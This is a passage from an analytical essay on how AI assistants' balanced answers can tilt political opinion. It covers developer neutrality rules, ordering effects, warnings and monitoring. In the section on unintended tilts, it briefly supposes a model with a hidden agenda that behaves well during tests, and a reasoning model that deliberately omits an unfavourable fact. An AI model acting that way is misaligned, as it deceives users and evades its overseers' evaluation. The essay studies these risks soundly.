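The clauses sometimes conflict. OpenAI asks for attention in proportion to "acceptance and evidential support" but doesn't say how to weight the two. In the town with the flooding river, 60% of residents prefer the wall, 30% the wetlands and 10% moving the houses, while the specialists split 20/50/30. If expert opinion is the measure of evidential support, the division of a 300-word answer depends on how much each standard counts.

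| Weight on acceptance / evidence | Flood wall | Wetlands | Moving houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 25% | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 50% / 50% | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| 25% / 75% | 90 | 135 | 75 |

All three answers follow OpenAI's clause, but the wall gets the most room in one and the wetlands in another.

The standard of evidence is less useful on moral questions. There is evidence about how euthanasia laws work in practice, but no agreed evidence about whether a person has a right to die. An assistant that used the clause to divide its attention among moral views would therefore have to rely mostly on acceptance, giving more space to more popular views. OpenAI also tells the assistant to answer moral questions with context such as laws and social norms, which tend to reflect views that have already prevailed.

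Giving most of an answer to the prevailing view fits badly with OpenAI's objection that refusals endorse the status quo, because such an answer also helps the status quo. It helps much less than a refusal does, since the reader at least learns that another view exists.

Proportional attention can also conflict with giving each position's strongest arguments. One way to reconcile them is for the assistant to give every position its best argument but spend fewer words on minority views. Chong and Druckman's experiments give this some support, since in them a strong argument mattered much more than a repeated one.

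It works less well when an argument needs facts. Moving the houses is a serious proposal only if the town can rehouse the families and pay for it, and 45 words leave little room to explain how. Hackenburg and colleagues found that claims backed by information persuade, so the strongest argument may no longer be strong when shortened. The assistant could technically satisfy both clauses and still make the minority view look weak.

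Anthropic's list has a different conflict, between using neutral terms and passing the ideological Turing test, which requires Claude to sound like a view's own supporters. Opponents of abortion often say "unborn child", and supporters of abortion rights often say "fetus". Each side may regard the other's word as loaded, but a description of either view that avoided its supporters' word could sound as if an outsider had written it. Claude could use each side's vocabulary, with attribution, in the paragraph about that side, but it would still have to pick a term for the opening and closing sentences.

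Comprehensiveness can also conflict with equal depth. If one side of a dispute has ten studies and the other has two, an answer that covers all of them will treat the first side in more depth. Anthropic's list partly avoids this because it calls for several perspectives only where there is no consensus, but many disputes have uneven evidence and no consensus.

### Tilts that nobody intended

Suppose training has led ChatGPT to put supporters of a proposal first in nine out of ten balanced answers, and nobody at OpenAI has noticed. Whether this breaks the rule against agendas depends on how one reads the rule.

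If the rule is read as being about intention, the habit doesn't break it. The assistant must not "attempt" to steer people "in pursuit of" an agenda, and a habit is neither an attempt nor an agenda. OpenAI uses similar language elsewhere, defining lying by omission as "deliberately" withholding information and promising never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". That promise, on its own, doesn't cover a slant that enters through training.

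There is a good case for reading the rule this way. Every arrangement has some influence, so a ban on influence would ban all answers. A hidden aim is also worse than a habit, because a model with a hidden aim of building support for a tax could change its tactics from one user to the next and behave well during tests. A habit of listing a tax's supporters first is easier to find and correct. It makes sense to ban the hidden aim outright and treat the habit as a defect.

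Read literally, however, the word "deliberately" oddly makes the rule harsher on a model that does more of the work. Many current models reason through a problem before they reply. Suppose such a model considers all four facts about the congestion charge, has room for only three, and drops one of the unfavourable ones. The resident who reads the reply then overestimates the chance of a good outcome. A literal reader could call this a lie, because the model withheld on purpose a fact that would have changed the resident's understanding. A careless model that never thought of the fourth fact would have written the same reply without lying.

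It is also hard to say whose agenda a trained habit would reflect. If the people who rated a model's answers tended to prefer arguments for the tax, the model might favour those arguments without having any aim of its own. Researchers could instead look for an agenda in the model's behaviour. If they checked 400 answers on separate issues and the tilts were random, about 200 would lean each way, give or take 10 or 20. If 280 leaned towards the same party, chance would be a very poor explanation, but a shared habit of wording could produce that pattern as easily as a hidden aim.

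On an effect-based reading, the habit breaks the rule if it influences readers. The best argument for this reading is that readers are no better off when a tilt is accidental. They also can't tell from the text whether it was intended, so they could never use an intention-based rule to hold a developer to account. Some of the rules do seem to concern effects. OpenAI's rule on customisation is about omissions that "could undermine" users' ability to form opinions. Anthropic says that a model fails to respect users' independence if it unfairly advantages some views, "perhaps by overtly or subtly arguing more persuasively for one side". One of Claude's character traits is to avoid producing rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views".

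These passages still depend on words like "unfairly" and "unduly". Measuring a shift in opinion doesn't show whether the influence was undue, because a better argument also changes people's minds. A rule based on effects would also need a baseline, and there is no agreed one.

The rules on objectivity avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on whether a reply gives the strongest arguments for each position, not on what the assistant intended or whether any reader changes their mind. OpenAI's tax reply leaves out the opponents' moral case, which arguably falls short of that standard even if the omission was accidental and affected no reader. OpenAI seems to accept that accidents count, since it acknowledges that training can "inadvertently teach behavior inconsistent with the Model Spec" and says it treats this as a serious bug.

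On this account, the rule against agendas is about intention, and the objectivity rules cover unintended tilts in selection, length and strength of argument. This seems the most sensible reading of the document as a whole. An accidental omission would then break a default that users can switch off, rather than a rule that the assistant must never break. Unintended tilts would be covered only where a specific clause mentions them. An assistant that unintentionally put supporters first in nine out of ten answers would not clearly break any rule, because the rule against agendas applies only to intentional steering and no other rule mentions this habit.

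### The American government's requirement

The United States has its own neutrality requirement for language models that federal agencies buy, and it also depends partly on intention. The July 2025 executive order on "woke" AI has two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle says that models must not manipulate their replies in favour of ideological dogmas. It also says that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into what a model writes, unless the user has asked for those judgements or can readily see them.

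The ban on intentional judgements is hard to apply to an accidental omission. The truth-seeking principle might cover one, because it calls for models to be truthful and objective, and to acknowledge uncertainty. That could apply to a missing fact or a misleading hedge, but not to two honest moral arguments of unequal length. The order doesn't set a standard for how much room each view gets or which comes first. Its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which American conservatives usually criticise.

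In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Under the order, a vendor can be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, specification or evaluations. A company could therefore point to a published rule that calls for the strongest arguments on each side while its model kept putting the same side first.

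## Can rules or design reduce the influence?

If a developer finds that its assistant puts supporters' arguments first in nine out of ten answers, it can correct the imbalance by randomising the order. This takes almost no effort and works even if the developer doesn't know whether readers favour what they read first or last. But each reader still sees one side first and may be influenced by that, even if the effects balance out across the public. Random ordering also doesn't change which arguments the assistant selects or emphasises.

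### Choosing the order at random

Suppose people read an answer about taxing the wealthy, and whichever side comes first gains *d* points on a 100-point scale among the people who read that version. Let *p* be the probability that supporters come first. A share *p* of readers moves *d* points towards the tax, and the remaining share, 1 − *p*, moves *d* points away from it. The net shift towards the tax is:

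`p × d − (1 − p) × d = d(2p − 1)`

The table gives the result for *d* = 2, which would leave the readers of the two versions four points apart.

| Chance that supporters come first | Net shift towards the tax | Distance each reader moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2 points |
| 0.9 | 1.6 points | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 points |

If one side comes first nine times out of ten instead of always, the net shift falls by only a fifth. Giving each side an even chance of coming first removes the net shift, whatever the size of *d*, even if *d* is negative because the side that comes last gains.

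The last column never changes. With an even chance and a million readers, about 500,000 people move two points towards the tax and about 500,000 move two points away. This helps before a referendum, because the errors no longer add up in one side's favour. It doesn't help a patient who asks about the case for and against an operation, because the patient is still pushed one way even if somebody else is pushed the other.

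The calculation also assumes that both sides gain equally from coming first, which may be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment, negative summaries gained far more from coming first than positive ones did. If opponents of the tax gained three points by coming first and supporters only one, putting each side first half the time would leave a net shift of one point against the tax (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3). To cancel that shift, the assistant would have to put supporters first three times out of four. A developer would need good measurements of this effect on each issue to justify doing so, and opponents would probably object anyway.

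Some answers also have a natural order. An objection is hard to follow before the reader knows what the proposal is. The assistant could describe the proposal in a sentence or two and then randomise the order of the cases for and against it.

In principle, a developer could also choose at random which arguments to include. The same argument would then not be left out every time, but some readers would miss the best argument for one side. Randomizing the order avoids this problem because every reader still gets the full content.

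### Alternating the two sides

Epstein and colleagues compared warnings with a change to the list of results in their 2017 experiments on searches about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The earlier figures for those experiments were percentage increases in votes for the favoured candidate. The table counts the people whose votes changed, including those who switched away from that candidate.

| What people saw | People | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away from him | Net gain |
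|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking, no warning | 800 | 182 | 29 | 153 |
| Biased ranking, warning banner | 800 | 120 | 32 | 88 |
| Biased ranking, banner and a label on every result | 800 | 102 | 50 | 52 |
| Alternating list, no warning | 400 | 52 (to Miliband) | 39 (to Cameron) | 13 (to Miliband) |

Alternating the results mainly affected which way people changed their votes. It cut the net gain from 19% of the group to 3%, which chance could easily produce, but it hardly changed how many people switched. With the biased rankings, 211 of 800 people changed their vote (26%), and with the alternating list 91 of 400 did (23%). Some of them presumably learned something useful from the pages, and others may have had such weak preferences that they would have answered differently if asked again.

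An assistant could borrow the idea by taking one consideration at a time. An answer on the tax might give both sides' views on revenue, then growth, then fairness. Supporters could go first on revenue and opponents on growth, so that neither side always came first. This layout would also make some omissions easier to see. Under a heading on fairness, OpenAI's sample tax reply would have an argument from supporters but none from opponents.

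The assistant would still choose the headings, and it could omit an argument that fits none of them without leaving a visible gap. The evidence is also indirect, because people in the search experiments chose among separate web pages, while someone reading a short answer usually sees all of it.

### What a warning does

The warnings on the biased rankings reduced the number of people who switched to the favoured candidate and increased the number who switched away from him, from 29 without a warning to 50 with the detailed labels. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this increase reflects reactance, the tendency to push back when someone seems to be trying to control your choice. If so, part of the improvement in the net shift came from a new influence in the opposite direction.

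Labels on each result also helped people find results favoring the other candidate. With these labels, clicks and reading time rose noticeably at the 16th result, where the biased lists switched candidates.

Whoever writes such a label must already know which way the material leans. A developer that knows an answer leans towards the tax should rewrite it rather than attach a warning, so warnings are mainly useful to outsiders who can't change the answer. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would detect and label biased rankings without the search company's cooperation. A similar extension for AI answers would need an automatic judge of balance, and current judges can give different verdicts when the order of the material changes.

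### Readers who notice, and readers who don't

Few people notice a tilt unprompted. In the search experiment, only 8.1% of participants who saw no warning complained of bias, compared with 21.5% of those who saw the banner and 23.4% of those who saw the labels. The 8.1% is a minimum, because the researchers counted only people who said something had bothered them and used a word such as "slanted" or "skewed".

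Without a warning, votes for the favoured candidate rose more among people who noticed the bias (67.9%) than among those who didn't (36.8%). Epstein and colleagues think people may have taken the slant as a sign of the candidate's quality, reasoning that he must be good if even the search results favour him. With the banner, people who noticed the bias moved less than the others (16.7% compared with 23.6%). With the detailed labels, they no longer moved less (15.9% compared with 13.3%).

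In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues report no sign of protection in their experiment with liberal and conservative chatbots, though knowing more about AI seemed to help a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less towards the conservative position on conservative topics. But only 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans said they knew that much, and the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

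These comparisons are weak evidence because people who notice a slant may differ from those who don't. A better method is to warn some people at random. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, with 2,144 Americans who each held a belief about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had three exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without deceiving anyone.

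Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message and a quarter saw a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Another quarter read that the model's training material leaned towards the other party. The last quarter read a stronger version of that warning, which added facts about political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. The table shows how much people's agreement with their original belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

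| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Biased against your party, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% estimate has a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34.4% abandoned it when they saw no message, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. Most of the chatbot's influence remained, though. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more rather than withdrawing from the conversation.

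The general notice made almost no difference. The preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* estimates its effect at 0.026 points, with a standard error of 0.089. That is consistent with a loss of persuasion of up to about a sixth, but not much more.

### Why some warnings fail

The notice that failed resembles the one many AI products already display. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University tested a similar disclaimer on AI writing assistants, which suggest how to finish a sentence. Williams-Ceci says in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the spread of these tools through Gmail, Google Docs and social media was one reason for the research.

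Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the two experiments, with more than 2,500 participants. People wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some of them saw suggestions from a model that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and their views were almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those of people who saw none. This was true even of people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the participants who had AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Telling people that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent the shift.

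An earlier experiment suggests that the basic effect is robust. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one answer changed what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

The warnings that worked were tested in a very different task from the ones that failed. The first task had a chatbot argue openly against something the person believed, while the second had a tool suggest endings for people's own sentences. Still, DiGiuseppe and Robison compared general warnings with warnings that named the direction of the bias within a single task, and only the second kind had a clear effect. A review of earlier work by Epstein and colleagues includes a similar case, in which general warnings about misleading material did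 little for people searching for information on vaccination unless the warnings came with clear facts. Unlike "this may be biased", a warning such as "this favours the other party" can help readers see which claims to doubt.

Warnings that a chatbot leans left or right also have drawbacks. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot argued for the view that experts hold, so people who resisted it kept a belief that most economists think is wrong. The researchers told Republicans that the model leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and the warnings' effect did not differ significantly between the parties. An accusation of bias therefore seems to reduce persuasion whether or not it is true, so a party could use one to discredit accurate answers it disliked.

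The stronger warning also lowered trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information (d = −0.10). People became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (−0.20) and less supportive of politicians using AI to look up policy (−0.24). The loss of trust was small, but it followed one message about one conversation. A label on every political answer might reduce trust more, or people might stop reading it. Lower trust isn't always bad, since some people probably trust these systems too much.

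The 28% reduction from a warning may not apply to balanced answers, because they make no open attempt to persuade. If it did, a warning would reduce a two-point order effect to about 1.4 points for each reader. Randomizing the order would remove the net shift across readers but still shift each reader by two points, so the two remedies could work together. However, the warning would need to specify the direction of the effect, which would vary if the order were random.

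### Naming what an answer leaves out

An assistant could also end an answer by naming what it had no room for. In the congestion charge example, nothing told the resident that an unfavourable fact was missing. The answer could have added a 13-word sentence, "This leaves out the effect on shops, which critics say would be harmful." The resident could then ask about the shops, or at least be a little less optimistic about the charge.

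The case for having an assistant list what its answer leaves out rests mostly on reasoning, though the finding that specific warnings work better than vague ones gives it some support. However, an assistant can list only the omissions it can identify. An argument that was rare in its training text may be missing from the list for the same reason that it is missing from the answer.

Links to sources let readers check a claim and see how much the answer has simplified it, but they help only people who open them. When Epstein's group put an answer box above search results, people clicked on fewer results. The assistant also chooses the links, so ten links on one side and two on the other would reproduce the tilt in the text and perhaps make it seem more authoritative.

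### Asking readers first

An assistant could ask readers which considerations matter to them instead of choosing for them. Someone who asks about the tax might choose to compare its effects on revenue and fairness and ignore growth. Readers would then make part of the selection themselves and at least know what they left out. But the assistant would still list the options, and the first option on a list has the same advantage as the first name on a ballot. Readers may also pick the considerations that suit their existing views.

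Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, review several designs of this kind. In one experiment with 94 university students, those who used a chatbot that asked probing questions scored higher on their research projects and on reflective thinking. In another, well-timed prompts about people's own thinking led them to explore more topics and ask more critical questions while searching with AI. These results concern learning and engagement, and don't show whether the same people would be harder to push towards one side.

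Another design requires users to state a position before the AI gives them counterarguments. Naaman does something similar, writing down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, according to Science News. Stating a position first should protect people who have a considered view, but it may also make them defend that view too strongly. In the homeopathy experiments, rating the research halfway through seems to have made people reluctant to contradict themselves. The design doesn't suit someone who knows nothing about the subject, such as a planning rule, because they have no position to state.

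### Several voices instead of one

In their review, Ghosh and colleagues mainly propose an interface with several characters. A user might see a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher side by side, and adjust their number and how much they differ. The aim is to make readers compare and judge the responses instead of treating a single polished answer as final.

Showing the disagreement openly could help, but using several AI characters to do it may also increase the influence. In a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues, included in the review, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars and violent video games more than a single agent did. Younger and less educated people were the most susceptible. If most of the characters lean the same way, the reader may feel outnumbered, even though one model produces them all.

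Using characters also involves choices like those in a balanced answer. Four characters can appear in 24 different orders. Their names have an effect too. The Optimist could expect a wealth tax to pay for schools or expect an economy without one to thrive, and whoever decides gives one side the more cheerful voice. Ghosh and colleagues propose this interface based on related research and call for studies of how people use it.

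### More detailed rules

Published rules could fill the gaps in the current ones. They might require that two cases appear in random order when either could come first, that claims with similar evidence get similar hedges, or that each side gets a moral argument if one side does.

Some of these rules are easier to enforce than others. A short program can count how often each side comes first in 1,000 answers. Checking hedges requires a judgement about the evidence for each claim, and checking moral arguments requires a list of the ones that count. A model may also break a rule, as Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues found when they tested models against guidelines from the models' own developers.

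Rules that are too detailed can also do harm. Requiring the same number of facts for each side, for example, would encourage padding. Rules on order seem the best place to start, because the assistant can follow them without changing the content of its answers.

### Coverage and length

Many of these remedies make answers longer. Suppose a question has eight reasonable views and each needs 60 words, so a full answer has 480 words. If the views are in random order and a reader stops after 240 words, each view has a 50% chance of being read. That reader would finish a 240-word answer with only four views, but nobody would see the other four.

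Neither option is clearly better. The full answer treats the views more equally, but it leaves each reader with a random half of the debate, and they may not realise how much is left. The short answer is easier to take in, but it gives the assistant's selection more influence.

An assistant could instead give each of the eight views one sentence, about 120 words in total, and offer to expand any of them. That fits the idea of grouping information into a few chunks, which Ghosh and colleagues take from video games, where players who control a group of characters usually have three to five to follow at once. The eight views might need to be combined into four groups, which the assistant would choose.

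Short answers have little room for facts, so they might influence readers less overall, but they would do the most harm to unfamiliar views that take longer to explain.

### One assistant and many readers

A two-point push from an assistant that millions of people use matters more than the same push from one newspaper among hundreds, partly because the assistant has more readers and partly because the influences of different sources can cancel each other out.

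Suppose each source of political information typically pushes its audience about two points, in a direction that has nothing to do with the other sources. With *n* sources and equal audiences, the typical push on the public as a whole is 2 ÷ √*n*. If the sources' tilts are related, with a correlation of *r*, the typical push is:

`2 × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)`

| Sources | Typical push on the public as a whole |
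|---|---|
| 100 unrelated sources | 0.2 points |
| 5 unrelated assistants | 0.9 points |
| 5 assistants with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.5 points |
| 1 assistant | 2.0 points |

Competition between assistants helps much less if they lean the same way, and there are signs that they do. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports a left-leaning bias across the models tested, which was stronger in larger models and didn't depend significantly on where a model came from. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes models from different developers changing people's essays in similar ways. In one part of that research, people who relied heavily on a model to write about whether money leads to happiness were 68.9% more likely to produce a neutral essay than people who wrote without one. Both findings suggest that asking a second assistant is a weaker check than asking a person who disagrees with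 you, though neither is about how balanced answers are arranged.

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* also argues that a small but systematic bias can matter when it recurs in billions of daily interactions. Naaman applies this argument to elections, telling Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip a result. If an assistant changed the votes of one reader in a hundred, it would need two million readers in the state to change that many votes. Those votes would also all have to move in the same direction, so a consistent tilt is more worrying than a varied one.

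Scale also makes the influence easier to reduce, because a developer can randomise the order of viewpoints in all its assistant's future answers, whereas hundreds of newspapers would each have to change their own habits.

### What many answers show

One answer that puts supporters first doesn't show a habit, because random ordering would put them first half the time. Ten answers are enough to reveal a strong habit, because if the order were random, supporters would come first in nine or more of them only about 1% of the time. A weak habit takes many more answers to detect. If supporters come first 55% of the time, someone would need to check about 780 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern.

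Ordinary readers don't collect hundreds of answers on separate issues, so they won't notice a weak pattern in how an assistant answers. Researchers can collect answers by sending their own questions, but they can't see real conversations, in which the assistant may adapt to information about the user. Epstein and colleagues describe the same problem with search results, which vary between people and leave no record. They conclude that detecting bias would require either the company's full cooperation or a large independent monitoring system.

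*Playing with the dials of belief* extends this concern to an assistant's settings. People outside the main companies can see little of how developers choose those settings, how often they change them or what the overall effects are. The side effects of earlier technologies often came to light only after outsiders investigated. Jakesch and colleagues likewise call for closer monitoring of the opinions built into language models.

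This kind of monitoring measures the text, so it can detect a slant but can't show whether the slant changed anyone's opinion. *Large Means Left* notes that estimating the influence would also require data on how much people use these models and how much they trust them.

### Other sources, and time to forget

Newspapers, relatives and party loyalty may each influence people more than a paragraph from an assistant does. Epstein and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how much rankings influence undecided voters.

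Competing sources don't always cancel an influence, though. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* cites an estimate by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that the 1996 arrival of Fox News, a conservative American television channel, led 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican, even though they had other channels. Fox News took a side and people watched it for hours at a time, so a balanced AI answer would presumably have much less influence.

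Effects may also fade. Most of the experiments on AI measured opinions within minutes, and a reader's opinion may move back within days. Even if it does, answers that always lean the same way still have a different effect from answers whose lean varies. Suppose each answer on an issue moves a reader half a point, and half of any earlier shift remains by the time the reader asks again. If every answer leans the same way, the total shift approaches 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or one point. If only a tenth remains, it approaches 0.56 points. If the answers lean at random, the shifts tend to offset each other.

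That calculation probably overstates the build-up, because an answer that repeats the same arguments adds little to what the reader already knows. It also doesn't apply to people who ask only once. A resident who looks up a local planning rule the evening before a vote may have no other source on the subject, and the effect may have little time to fade.
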